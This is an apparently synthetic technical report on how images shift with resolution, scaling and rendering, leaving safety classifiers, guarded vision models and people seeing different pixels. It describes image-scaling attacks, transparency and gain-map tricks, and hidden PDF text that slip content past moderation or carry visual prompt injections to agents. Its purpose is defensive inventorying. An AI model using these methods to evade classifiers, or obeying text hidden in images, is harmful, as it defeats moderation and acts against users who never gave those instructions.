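# Images that change meaning with resolution, scaling or rendering, and how to check what safety classifiers and models see

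## How one image becomes several different inputs

An online service that accepts pictures usually passes each one to several recipients. A safety classifier, a model or service that judges whether an image breaks a content policy, checks it first. A person sees it on a screen, and another model may describe it, answer questions about it or act on what it shows. This second model is called the guarded model because the safety classifier screens its inputs. Strictly speaking, the person, the safety classifier and the guarded model often see different images, because software decodes, resizes and displays the file differently for each of them. The arrangement is nevertheless based on the assumption that all three see the same image.

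Most of these differences are harmless, but some change what the picture shows, either by accident or because somebody designed the file that way. A correct verdict on one version may then be wrong for another. In this report, a "view" is the array of pixels that one person, program or model receives from a file.

### From file to pixels

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a small set of numbers, usually three, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Resolution is the width and height of the grid, so an image with a resolution of 3840 by 2160 has about 8.3 million pixels. Most files store the grid in a compressed format such as JPEG, PNG or WebP, and many also carry extra data, such as a transparency value for every pixel, the camera's orientation, or further frames of an animation. Decoding turns the file back into a grid, and whoever writes the decoder has to decide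 which of the extra data to apply.

Transparency shows how much can hang on that decision. A paper on transparent video, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), gives the usual rule for the colour that appears on screen:

P = αC + (1 − α)B

C is the colour stored in the file, B is the colour of the background behind the image, and α runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). A black pixel with α = 0.5 appears mid-grey on a white page and black on a black one. A program that discards α produces black in both cases. C also differs between formats. As *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) explains, PNG stores the colour without multiplying it by α, while OpenEXR stores it already multiplied.

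After decoding an image, the software resizes it, or resamples it, by computing a new grid of pixels from the old one. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies a single source pixel for each output pixel. Bilinear resampling takes a weighted average of a few neighbouring source pixels. With either method, a smaller grid holds less information than the original.

Systems shrink images partly because many models accept only one input size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine well-known vision models, all with fixed input sizes, ranging from 32 by 32 to 299 by 299 pixels. Newer models are more flexible, but larger images cost more to process. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation for its Claude models, each block of 28 by 28 pixels counts as one unit of cost, and each model has a ceiling. By default, the service shrinks most images above that ceiling.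 OpenAI also resizes images, under rules that depend on the model and the level of detail the customer selects.

### The models that receive the pixels

Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a safety classifier with a published design. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, it takes an image and a written policy and returns probabilities for "Yes" (the image violates the policy) and "No". Google recommends it as an input filter for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and as an output filter for image generators.

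*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) evaluates Google's image safety classifier of the same name on an internal test set of about 500 images per category. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of violations caught, of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence. These scores measure how well the classifier judges the pixels it receives, not whether anyone else receives the same pixels. The paper also excludes from the classifier's scope harmless pictures that become harmful through the text laid over them. That exclusion matters here because text is among the first things to disappear when an image shrinks.

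Some VLMs work as agents, using tools to take actions such as clicking, sending email or running code. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which a model treats text in content supplied by others, including text inside an image, as an instruction from its user. A difference between views of an image can therefore do more than let a prohibited image through moderation. It can also cause an agent to follow text that the user could not see and take an action that the user never asked for.

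### One upload, from file to screen

Suppose someone uploads a 3840 by 2160 photograph to a service that screens images with ShieldGemma 2 and then passes them to a Claude model. The pixels can first change when the server decodes the file. The software may turn the picture upright, put a background colour behind transparent areas, convert the colours, or pick one frame from an animation. It may also store a recompressed copy to save space.

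Next the server makes a thumbnail for the page, say 320 by 180 pixels. The scaling ratio is the original width or height divided by the reduced width or height. Here it is 12, so each thumbnail pixel stands for 144 pixels of the original. Someone scrolling through the page may see only the thumbnail.

The safety classifier needs its own copy of the photograph. Google built its classifier ShieldGemma 2 on the Gemma 3 model, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes an image encoder that accepts only squares of 896 by 896 pixels. Fitting the whole photograph into that square shrinks its width by a factor of 4.3 and its height by 2.4, so objects look narrower than they should. The team acknowledge that in large or non-square images, the fixed size can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To address this, they provide an optional procedure that cuts the picture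 into several crops and resizes each one separately. An operator can switch it off for speed, so two installations of the same Gemma model may receive different inputs from the same file.

The guarded model receives a different version of the image from the classifier. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude models from version 4.7 onward receive this photograph at 2576 by 1449 pixels, and older ones at 1456 by 819. The larger version has more than four times as many pixels as the classifier's square, so the model could read small print that the classifier could not. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service also pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels, corrects the orientation and may convert the format. It turns PDF pages into images at dimensions that the sender does not control.

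Finally, the browser scales the picture to fit the page and the device, the page supplies a background colour, and the reader may zoom. Xiao and colleagues found that mainstream browsers could display different content when a page shrank an altered image. They pointed out that automatic zooming might therefore show different pictures to people with different screens.

### Four causes of difference

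The changes along this route come down to four causes.

| Cause | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail lost or distorted in shrinking | The smaller grid cannot hold the detail, which vanishes or turns into false patterns | Small print blurs away; a striped shirt shows ripples |
| Coarse shapes that emerge at small size | Shrinking removes the detail that had drawn attention away from a larger pattern | A mosaic of tiny photographs becomes a face |
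| Content too faint or too small for one viewer | The content is in the pixels, but one recipient cannot make it out | A person overlooks pale grey text on white that a model reads |
| File features that one program applies and another ignores | Two programs produce different pictures from the same file | A person watches a whole animation; a model gets its first frame |

Shrinking can erase every difference between two images. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs of images that call for opposite answers to the same question but are bit-for-bit identical by the time they reach a VLM. Resizing is a fixed weighted sum, so some differences between images cancel out. In each of the 18 pairs scored, the model's internal values for its decision were identical for both images. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer cannot help, because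 it never received the information that distinguishes them. The construction works for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations checked, and the researchers proved that it cannot work for the other three. They caution that these artificial pairs do not by themselves explain errors on natural images, but the pairs do show that a person cannot be sure what a model received by inspecting the original image.

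The striped shirt is an example of aliasing, a distortion in which false patterns appear because an image is sampled too sparsely to represent its fine detail. A better resizing method can greatly reduce aliasing, but it has much less effect on coarse shapes that emerge at small size. Even a faithful reduction shows those shapes, and a person who steps back from the screen may notice them too.

One recipient can detect faint or tiny content that another misses, even when both get exactly the same pixels. Detection depends on the viewer's eyesight and display, or on the particular model. Processing can increase this difference. Anthropic warns, for example, that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, so if a service recompresses an image after the safety check, the text may be less legible than it was when checked.

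Some file features can turn one image into different inputs without any resizing. These include transparency, animation and the gain map, a second image stored in a photo file that bright, high-dynamic-range (HDR) displays use to adjust the standard image. A person may also see a caption that a photo program has taken from the file's metadata, which Claude models don't receive, according to Anthropic.

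### The difference from adversarial examples

An image that changes with scaling or rendering can give a person and a model different pixels, which sets it apart from an ordinary adversarial example. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes adversarial examples as inputs with imperceptible alterations that change a model's prediction. In the ordinary case, the person and the model get the same pixels, so if the person sees a sheep and the model answers "wolf", the mistake is the model's.

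When a person and a model disagree about an image, the model may be right about the version it received. In the main example from Xiao and colleagues, a person sees a sheep at full size, but the shrunken version that reaches the classifier shows a wolf, so "wolf" is the correct answer for that input. This is an image-scaling attack, an alteration that is hard to notice at full size and changes the image's content after shrinking.

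The remedy depends on whether recipients get different pixels or a model misjudges the pixels it gets. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that image-scaling attacks do not depend on the model, its features or its training data, and would work even against a network that resisted adversarial examples perfectly. Retraining the classifier therefore does not stop these attacks, and neither does replacing it with another model behind the same resizing step. Similarly, giving every recipient identical pixels does not help a model that misjudges them.

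An operator who can save the exact array that went into the model can tell the cases apart by showing it to a person. If the person also sees a wolf, the pipeline changed the picture; if the person sees a sheep, the model is the likelier cause. A person can miss pale text that is still in the array, so the operator needs to enlarge the array and raise its contrast before blaming the model. Finding one fault doesn't rule out the other. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* studies images that exploit the resizing step and the model's weaknesses together.

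Steganography, which hides data in a file so that its presence goes unnoticed, is also different from an image-scaling attack. It needs a matching decoder to recover the data, whereas in an image-scaling attack, as Xiao and colleagues note, the resizing software that the service already runs reveals the hidden content.

### Origin of the research

Xiao and colleagues started this line of research at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019. They showed that the default resizing functions of three popular deep-learning frameworks could turn one picture into another, and they did the same on four commercial cloud services. They named content moderation among the uses at risk, though their images were only proofs of concept. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to resizing methods that use only a few of the source pixels. The same year, *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn,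 2020) brought the problem to policy readers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fixed input sizes later became less common, but *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that shrinking an image could still expose deployed assistants to instructions their users had not seen. Research in 2026 went beyond the classic attack. Besides the work of Cakiroglu and colleagues on identical inputs, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that a VLM could read text at a smaller size after failing to read it at a larger one. In November, *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reported that automated systems can read the standard image in an HDR photo while people with HDR screens see a different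 picture.

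## Listing what each part of a system receives

Different people usually set the image sizes used within one service. A web developer picks the thumbnail size, the makers of the safety classifier fix its input size, and the provider of the guarded model may change its sizing rules with a new release. To find out where the copies of an image differ, an operator therefore needs a list of every component that receives the image and the steps that produced each copy.

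### What to record

Each component's entry starts with the name and version of its decoder, the software library that turns the file into pixels. The decoder is part of the installation rather than the model, so two teams can run the same model with different decoders. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, a guide to the company's open Gemma models, the usable file formats depend on the framework a developer chooses for converting images.

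The next item to list is the target size, which is the number of pixels the model processes. Google calls this the "interpreted resolution". The resolution of the upload can be many times higher.

Along with the target size, the entry needs to state how the software fits the image to that size, which resampling method it uses, and what happens to files that are too large. Software can fit a wide photograph into a square by squeezing it, which makes letters narrower, by cropping the sides, which removes whatever was there, or by adding blank borders, which leaves fewer pixels for the picture itself. Two resampling methods can produce different pictures at the same size. Some services shrink files that are too large without notice, and others return an error.

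| Component | Where to find its settings | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnailer | The service's own code | It may crop to a square; other components may read the thumbnail instead of the upload |
| Hash matcher | The specification of the hash | It works on a much smaller copy than the other components |
| Safety classifier | The installed model's image-processing configuration, or the vendor's documentation | It may judge one image at a time |
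| Guarded model | The provider's rules for the exact model and settings in use | Default settings differ between model versions |
| Human reviewer | The review tool | The tool may show a thumbnail or a recompressed copy |
| End user | The page layout and the user's device | Zoom, dark mode and HDR screens change the picture |

If a component receives a copy that another component has already shrunk, its entry should list both steps in order. This is likely to happen because smaller images cost less to process. By Anthropic's figures, processing a thousand images with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $19.14 at 3840 by 2160 pixels and about $5.18 at 1000 by 1000. The company advises customers who do not need the extra detail to shrink images before sending them. A team that follows this advice adds its own resizing step, which an inventory copied from the provider's documentation would not include.

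### How the main providers resize images

Anthropic publishes its rule for Claude in full, with code. The company calls its unit of cost, the block of 28 by 28 pixels, a visual token. For an image of width w and height h, the count is:

tokens = ⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If the image is too large, the service finds the largest size with the same proportions that stays within limits on tokens and on the longer side. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the limits are 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels. For other Claude models, they are 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels.

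The token limit determines the size of nearly all photographs and screenshots, while the limit on the longer side matters only for elongated images such as panoramas. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page is scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which is over the token limit, so an older Claude model receives it at 924 by 1,307. Someone who checked only the side lengths would wrongly record the page as unchanged.

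OpenAI covers images with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and customers set the level of detail to "low", "high", "original" or "auto". The meaning of these names varies by model. With GPT-6 Astra, "low" fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "original" keeps the full size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. With GPT-5.4, "low" and "high" both limit each side to 2,048 pixels, but "low" can deliver a larger image because it allows 6,144 patches and "high" allows only 2,500.

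The default is "auto", and its meaning has changed too. It works like "high" for GPT-5.4 and like "original" for GPT-5.5, where "original" allows up to 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels per side. It also works like "original" for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but those models have no patch limit that triggers shrinking. If a service that has never set the level of detail upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, a 4000 by 3000 photograph will reach the guarded model at full size instead of about 1830 by 1370 pixels. The model will receive almost five times as many pixels as before, while the safety classifier in front of it will receive the same input as before. A review of the service's image code would not reveal the change, because no image setting has changed.

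Google's *Media resolution* lists Gemini's image settings in tokens, not pixel dimensions. An image gets about 280 tokens at "low", 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra high". The default for Gemini 3 and 4 models is 1,120. Developers can set the level separately for each image, so two images in the same request may arrive with different amounts of detail. For PDFs, the model receives the file's own text along with the page images at the listed settings. A classifier that receives only the page images does not get that separate text.

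The number of pixels per token varies between models. A Claude token covers 784 pixels and an OpenAI patch covers 1,024. Google's open model Gemma 3 turns a square of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 tokens, so each token covers 3,136 pixels. Gemini's pixel size is best listed as "unknown" until it can be replaced with a measured estimate of the smallest text the model can read.

The three providers' sizing rules also don't specify the resampling method. An operator can choose the method by shrinking the image to its final dimensions before sending it, so that the provider has nothing to resize. Anthropic recommends this for tasks that depend on exact positions in an image, and operators can calculate the right size with the reference code.

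### What moderation classifiers receive

The open classifier ShieldGemma 2 receives much less detail than the current commercial models because it inherits Gemma 3's input size of 896 by 896 pixels. It also uses Gemma 3's image-processing code but does not support the optional crops, according to the *ShieldGemma 2* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers software library.

A classifier and the model it guards can therefore receive different images even when they share an origin. If an operator puts ShieldGemma 2 in front of a Gemma 3 model and turns cropping on, the guarded model receives close-ups that the classifier doesn't. Turning cropping off would make their inputs match, but the guarded model would read documents less well.

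The classifier and the model it guards can also receive different numbers of images per call. *ShieldGemma 2* describes a classifier for single images and excludes conversations that mix text and pictures. A request to Claude may contain up to 600 images, or 100 for models with a smaller context window, and OpenAI accepts up to 1,500. The guarded model can connect a picture on one page with a sentence on another, while a single-image classifier judges each page alone. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier derived from Llama 4 Scout, accepts several images in one prompt, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. An operator could use it to judge the pages together, but would still have to record the size at which each page arrives.

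LlavaGuard, another open classifier, takes its input size from its base model. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on top of LLaVA-OneVision, a general-purpose VLM. Hugging Face's *LLaVA-OneVision* describes a technique that splits the image into nine patches. LlavaGuard may therefore keep small text that ShieldGemma 2 loses, although the number of patches alone does not determine the final resolution. The installed copy's configuration file is the place to check the resolution, because a later release of LlavaGuard may use a different base model.

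Many services also run a hash matcher before any classifier. It computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited images. Common designs first shrink the picture to a small grey grid, so small print has almost no effect on the result. A match means that the picture as a whole resembles a known one, so an operator can't infer anything about the content of any text in the picture from the absence of a match.

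### A worked example

Suppose a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels includes a line of capital letters 20 pixels high. The text height at each destination is 20 times the reduced image height, divided by 3,000. For current Claude models, the largest permitted size is 2212 by 1659, which uses 79 × 60 = 4,740 of the 4,784 tokens allowed. One more pixel of width would add a column of blocks and bring the total to 4,800. At the permitted size, the text is 20 × 1659 / 3000 ≈ 11 pixels high.

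| Recipient and setting | Image received | Height of the text, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" or default | 4000 × 3000 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, default | about 3670 × 2750 | 18 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, "low" | 2048 × 1536 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, default; GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1830 × 1370 | 9 |
| Older Claude models | 1269 × 952 | 6.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 896 × 896 | 6.0 |
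| GPT-4.1, "high" or default | 1024 × 768 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 2.6 |
| A classifier with a 224 × 224 input | 224 × 224 | 1.5 |

A capital E has three horizontal bars with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels. At 11 pixels it has more than enough. At 6 pixels a capital may still be legible, but a lower-case e in the same line is only about 4 pixels high, which is too few for its own three bars and two gaps. At 1.5 pixels a line of text blurs into grey, and no classifier could recover the words, however well trained. An input of 224 by 224 is well within the range of input sizes for the older vision models that Xiao and colleagues examined.

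ShieldGemma 2 receives a more degraded image than the table shows. Fitting the photograph into a square shrinks its width by a factor of 4.5 but its height by only 3.3, so each letter also becomes a quarter narrower relative to its height. An older Claude model receives letters of almost the same height with their proportions intact.

The difference in letter height between two components matters more here than the height either one receives. Compared with ShieldGemma 2, a current Claude model receives the letters at nearly twice the height, GPT-6 Astra at its default setting receives them at more than three times the height, and an older Claude model receives them at almost the same height. If GPT-6 Astra is set to "low", ShieldGemma 2 receives more detail than the model it screens images for. That is safer for small text, but not for coarse shapes that become recognisable only when an image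 shrinks.

### Images above the limit

A single setting can determine whether a service rejects a large image or shrinks it. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6. At "original" detail, the image needs 188 × 188 = 35,344 patches, which is above the absolute limit of 30,000, so the service rejects it. At "high" detail, the service shrinks it to 2,500 patches, or 1600 by 1600 pixels, and accepts it.

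"Auto" behaves like "original" in this model, so a customer who doesn't change the setting gets the error. A developer might then have the application retry at "high", which would create a second view of the image with a scaling ratio of 3.75. This view needs its own line in the inventory because only very large uploads would trigger it, and ordinary test images would miss it. The older GPT-5.5 would accept the same image at "original" and shrink it to about 3200 by 3200, while a current Claude model would receive it at 1932 by 1932.

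Claude accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels per side, but a stricter limit applies when a request contains more than 20 images, and Anthropic advises keeping both sides within 3,000 pixels for those requests. Images from earlier in a conversation count towards the 20 if the application sends them again, so a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph that Claude accepted at the start of a long conversation can cause a rejection later. The file size limit depends on the platform. Anthropic's own service accepts up to 10 megabytes per image, and Amazon Bedrock, which offers the same models, accepts up to 5.

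With a rejection, the operator at least knows that something happened, whereas automatic shrinking leaves no trace in the response. Anthropic lets customers choose between them. A developer can set an image to be rejected if it is too large, and the error then includes the largest dimensions that would fit. This guards against unplanned changes, such as a new source of larger images. It also covers requests that name more than one model, because the image then has to fit the limits of all of them. For example, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot fits a current Claude model but would have to be reduced to 1456 by 819 for an older model named in the same request.

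The inventory should include the setting's limits. The service still pads the image, corrects its orientation and converts its format, and the setting is not available for PDF documents. Developers can test an image in advance with Anthropic's token-counting service, but only if they embed the image in the request rather than linking to it.

### How resolution changes accuracy

Differences in image size matter because models read text poorly in small images. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares briefly trained test versions of a 2-billion-parameter model whose image encoders took squares of 256, 448 or 896 pixels. Every encoder passed 256 tokens to the language model, so the versions differed in the number of pixels they received but not in the amount of image data the language model handled. As the input size increased, accuracy on questions about scanned documents rose from 31.9% to 45.4%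 and then to 59.8%. Accuracy on text in everyday photographs rose from 44.1% to 53.5% and then to 58.0%.

The same team measured the effect of adding crops to the finished models, before instruction training:

| Test | 4B, no crops | 4B, with crops | 27B, no crops | 27B, with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 72.8 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 90.4 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 44.1 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 76.4 |
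| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 58.9 | 60.8 | 68.6 | 70.2 |

The crops helped the larger model less than the smaller one on documents (4.8 points against 8.2), about the same on text in photographs, and more on infographics (17.0 against 12.9). Without crops, the larger model still beat the smaller model with them, so a bigger model can make up for some lost detail, but the crops raised its score on every test. Both models gained far more on infographics, which pack small text into tall or wide pages, than on photographs of shop signs and labels, where scores rose by less than 2 points.

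Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola tested five of them for OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers. Each model answered 1,730 exam-style questions from the benchmark MMMU-Pro Vision, once at "low" detail and once at "auto". All five scored higher at "auto", GPT-4.1 by 17.4 percentage points, GPT-5.5 by 13.8, GPT-5.4 mini by 9.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2. With one run per setting, chance could explain much of a gap of two or three points, so the test is weak evidence about Gemini. The gaps for the OpenAI models are far too large for chance to explain much of them.

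Longer reasoning did not make up for the lost detail. At "low", GPT-5.5 produced 1,180 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 730 at "auto", and still scored lower. One question was about a 2239-by-1279-pixel engineering drawing, and its four possible answers differed only in the position of thin lines. The model answered correctly at "auto" but wrongly at "low", where it reasoned for longer. These results apply more to screenshots and documents than to photographs, because text and screenshots make up about 95% of the benchmark.

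One result does not fit OpenAI's current documentation. Pola describes "low" as a reduction to 512 by 512 pixels, and GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper and less accurate at that setting. Under the rules OpenAI listed in October 2026, however, "low" should give this model at least as many pixels as "auto". Either the company changed the rule after the test or the documentation does not describe what the service did. Either way, an operator who copied the rule into an inventory would have had a wrong entry at some point. Each entry should include the date it was checked, and a quick test with text of known sizes is a better basis than the documentation alone.

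The evidence for moderation classifiers is less direct. *ShieldGemma 2* reports accuracy by type of harm, not by image size. Helff and colleagues likewise report results by harm category and by how clear-cut each case is. The larger LlavaGuard model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 90.8%, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy when the offending detail takes up a fiftieth of the frame.

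The Gemma 3 results offer the closest comparison, because Google built ShieldGemma 2 from the 4-billion-parameter model in the table. Without crops, that model lost 8 points on documents and 13 on infographics, and ShieldGemma 2 always works without crops. Those losses should not be subtracted from its moderation scores, because nudity or a large weapon usually fills enough of the picture to stay recognizable at 896 pixels, and Google trained the classifier partly on synthetic images of many shapes and sizes, so its training included squeezed pictures. The loss is likely to matter most for custom policies that depend on reading, such as a ban on posting people's addresses. An operator with such a policy should test the classifier on labelled screenshots and scanned pages before relying on its published scores.

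## Reducing each file to a single rendering

Some of the differences in an inventory come from how decoders handle a file's extra features, not from resizing. An operator can remove most of these differences by decoding and flattening the upload into a single image, called a normalized copy, and giving every recipient that copy instead of the upload.

Even a plain JPEG does not decode to exactly the same pixels in every library. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) traces the variation to the step that turns compressed data back into pixel values, where some libraries use a faster but less exact calculation. These differences are usually too small to see, but the features below can change what the picture shows.

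### Transparency and background colour

Transparency lets a designer place a logo or sticker on any page, but there is no default background colour. Xia and Chen (2025) point out in *AlphaDog* that browsers and image viewers use different ones for the same file.

Software that prepares images for models varies too. vLLM, a program for running open models, blends transparent images onto white by default but lets the operator choose another colour. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*, a developer notes that the image code for the model Pixtral also uses white. A reply says the code for Qwen 2 VL seems to turn transparent areas black. Black lettering on a transparent background is easy to read on white but disappears on black.

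Other programs discard the transparency values and keep only the stored colours. This can bring back erased parts of an image, because colours can remain in a file under areas that look empty, as FotoForensics demonstrates. For example, someone who erases the beach around a friend in a holiday photo may upload a file that still contains it.

Xia and Chen found that most of the 100 image recognition systems they tested discard transparency, which allows one file to show a person and a model different pictures. As a defence, they propose checking the image's histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness. The histograms of their altered images split into separate groups, and the check detected every altered image. That result covers only images made by their own method, and a harmless graphic with few shades could also have a split histogram. Blending the upload onto a known background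 is safer, because neither the person nor the model then sees the stored colours, and the service does not have to guess which files are suspicious.

UTSA, the researchers' university, reports in *Exposing AI Oversights* that Chen and Xia have been working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on fixes. Progress looks uneven. When Shen and colleagues tested the technique again in 2026, eight of nine VLMs recognized the content a person would see, but five of six commercial moderation services did not. The most likely explanation is that most VLM providers now apply transparency while most moderation services still discard it. If so, in a system that combines the two, the VLM would receive an image closer to what the user sees than the safety classifier would.

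### Orientation tags

Many phones and cameras store portrait photos sideways and add a tag with the rotation that a viewer should apply. The tag is part of the file's EXIF data, a block of camera information. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, examined an archive of holiday photos and found that 40 of the 155 that display in portrait orientation depend on such a tag.

Photo viewers generally apply the tag, but machine-learning software often ignores it. The documentation for PyTorch's *decode_image*, a common image-loading function, lists rotation as an option that is off by default. The option covers only JPEG and PNG, although the function also reads GIF and WebP. Shi and Gong checked the official loading code of five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs and found that four ignored the tag. Human reviewers can also see the image sideways. CloudFactory's *How to handle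 EXIF rotation* lists the company's image-labelling tool, Hasty, among the programs that ignore the tag.

HEIF, a format that many phones use, has its own rotation setting, and under the standard, viewers should ignore the EXIF orientation tag. According to the documentation for pillow-heif, a library that reads these files, some macOS programs apply the tag anyway, and not always consistently.

A sideways photograph can make a model much less accurate. Shi and Gong turned three photos in each set of twelve and measured how well 3D models located the cameras, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most robust model lost 0.03 and the least robust lost 0.36. The models' confidence did not reliably identify the rotated photos. In the two models that lost the most accuracy, a rotated photo had lower confidence than an upright one in only 70% and 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Moderation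 classifiers do a different job, so the size of their loss may differ, but an operator has no reason to expect a classifier's output to show that an image is sideways.

Researchers can also miss the problem. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an error in its own early analysis. One program loaded a phone photo sideways and another loaded it upright, and the mismatch looked like an effect of the model being studied.

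Tags can also be wrong. In the camera files of a standard 3D benchmark, all 34 sideways photos are tagged as upright. Shi and Gong tested two classifiers that guess the right orientation from the picture. Both corrected at least 95% of rotated photos, but they also wrongly turned 3% to 5% of upright ones. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 uploads are sideways and have no usable tag. A classifier that corrects 95% of those but wrongly turns 4% of upright photos would fix about 1,900 pictures and spoil about 3,900.

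A gravity estimator, which infers from the scene which way is down, did better. It left all 407 upright photos unchanged. It corrected 97% of the photos the researchers had turned sideways, but only 15% of the upside-down ones. Shi and Gong advise applying the tag when there is one, using a gravity estimator when there is no reliable tag, and checking separately for upside-down photos.

### Colour profiles and gamma

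A colour profile relates the numbers in a file to actual colours, and gamma is the curve that relates a stored number to an amount of light. The 2022 draft of W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* explains that PNG files can include this information so that colours match across platforms. W3C published the final version in June 2025. It adds support for HDR and for colour spaces with more vivid colours than the web's usual one, according to the blog post *PNG 3.0 Now Supports Native Animation and HDR* (2025).

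A program that ignores the colour profile passes on the raw numbers, so the strongest colours in a photo look duller than they did to its owner. Ignoring an unusual gamma value can darken shadows until faint detail disappears. The number of bits per colour can cause a similar fault. PyTorch's function returns values up to 65,535 for a 16-bit PNG and up to 255 for most other images, and code written for the smaller range may garble the picture. A wrong profile rarely hides the subject of a photograph, but it matters more for pale text, where a small change in contrast can decide whether a model reads it.

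### Animation frames and embedded previews

PNG, GIF and WebP files can all hold animations. Older PNG decoders show only a static image, which doesn't have to be one of the animation's frames. A safety classifier that uses such a decoder may therefore approve the static image without checking any of the frames that visitors will see. W3C's draft gives animated PNGs their own media type, but the uploader's software declares the type, so the server needs to inspect the file to tell whether it's animated.

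Cameras also save a small preview inside a photo so that file browsers can display it quickly. Model loaders generally skip the preview and decode the full picture. Some editing programs don't update the preview when the photo is edited, so it may still show a person who was cropped out. If a review tool displays previews, the reviewer may be judging a scene that is no longer in the main image.

### How gain maps work

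A modern phone camera records a wider range of brightness than an ordinary screen can show. A gain map lets one photo file serve both ordinary and HDR screens. According to ISO, its standard *Digital photography* (ISO 21496-1:2025), published in July 2025, defines the gain map, its metadata and how to apply both. The file contains a baseline image and a gain map that converts it into an alternate version with a different range of brightness. This takes less space than storing two complete pictures and avoids the need to keep two files together.

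Android Developers' *Ultra HDR Image Format v1.1* describes the version for Android phones. The file begins with a complete standard JPEG. The gain map follows as a second JPEG, which can have a different resolution. It records how much brighter or darker each part of the HDR picture should be than in the standard one. A viewer that supports the format decodes both JPEGs and combines them. In a photo of a sunset, for example, the sun may become much brighter while the people in front of it hardly change.

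The result depends on the screen's spare brightness, which is how much brighter than ordinary page white it can go at that moment. This changes with the device's settings, the light in the room and the number of bright pixels already on the screen. If a photo allows highlights four times as bright as ordinary white but the screen can reach only three times, the viewing software shows them at up to three times. If the screen has no spare brightness, the software shows the standard image. One file can therefore have many renderings, and the same phone may show different ones indoors and in sunlight.

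Older decoders read the standard JPEG at the front of the file and ignore the rest. The format's designers intended this so that people could open the photo in software that predates gain maps. Viewing software should also use the standard image if the gain map's metadata is invalid. Automated systems often read only the standard image too, which is harmless as long as both versions show the same scene. The format is meant to preserve the tonal relationships between objects, but decoders don't enforce this, and Shen and colleagues exploited that in their 2026 study.

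Ordinary editing can accidentally make the two versions show different content. Android Developers' *Edit Ultra HDR images* warns that the gain map keeps the old picture's brightness information when a developer changes the image's content with standard editing methods, so the developer may have to edit or remove the map. If a service blurs a face in the standard image and keeps the old gain map, an HDR screen could show traces of the original face. Cropping and rotating with Android's standard methods do not cause this problem.

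### PDF pages and their text

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page and, separately, information for recovering its text, which lets people search the document, copy from it or listen to it with a screen reader. The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the visible text, and ordinary documents contain mismatches. A scanned contract may carry an invisible layer of machine-recognized text with mistakes, or a program may read a two-column page in the wrong order.

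People see the rendered page, while many AI services extract the text, and some, such as Gemini, give the model both the page and the text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) found that all seven commercial AI services tested could receive text that differed from the visible page, depending mainly on the software that prepared the document.

Their strongest defence is to turn every page into an image and let the model read only that image. The service has to do this for every document. One commercial chat product resisted all the test files at 1, 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages it apparently switched to extracting text without notifying users. An operator can avoid relying on the provider's choice by converting the pages to images before sending them.

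Filters for hidden text cover fewer cases. Liu and Ming tested one that comes with OpenDataLoader, a program that extracts text for AI systems. The filter removed some kinds of text that do not appear on the page but missed others. It also offered no protection when a visible word extracts as a different word, because no text is hidden in that case.

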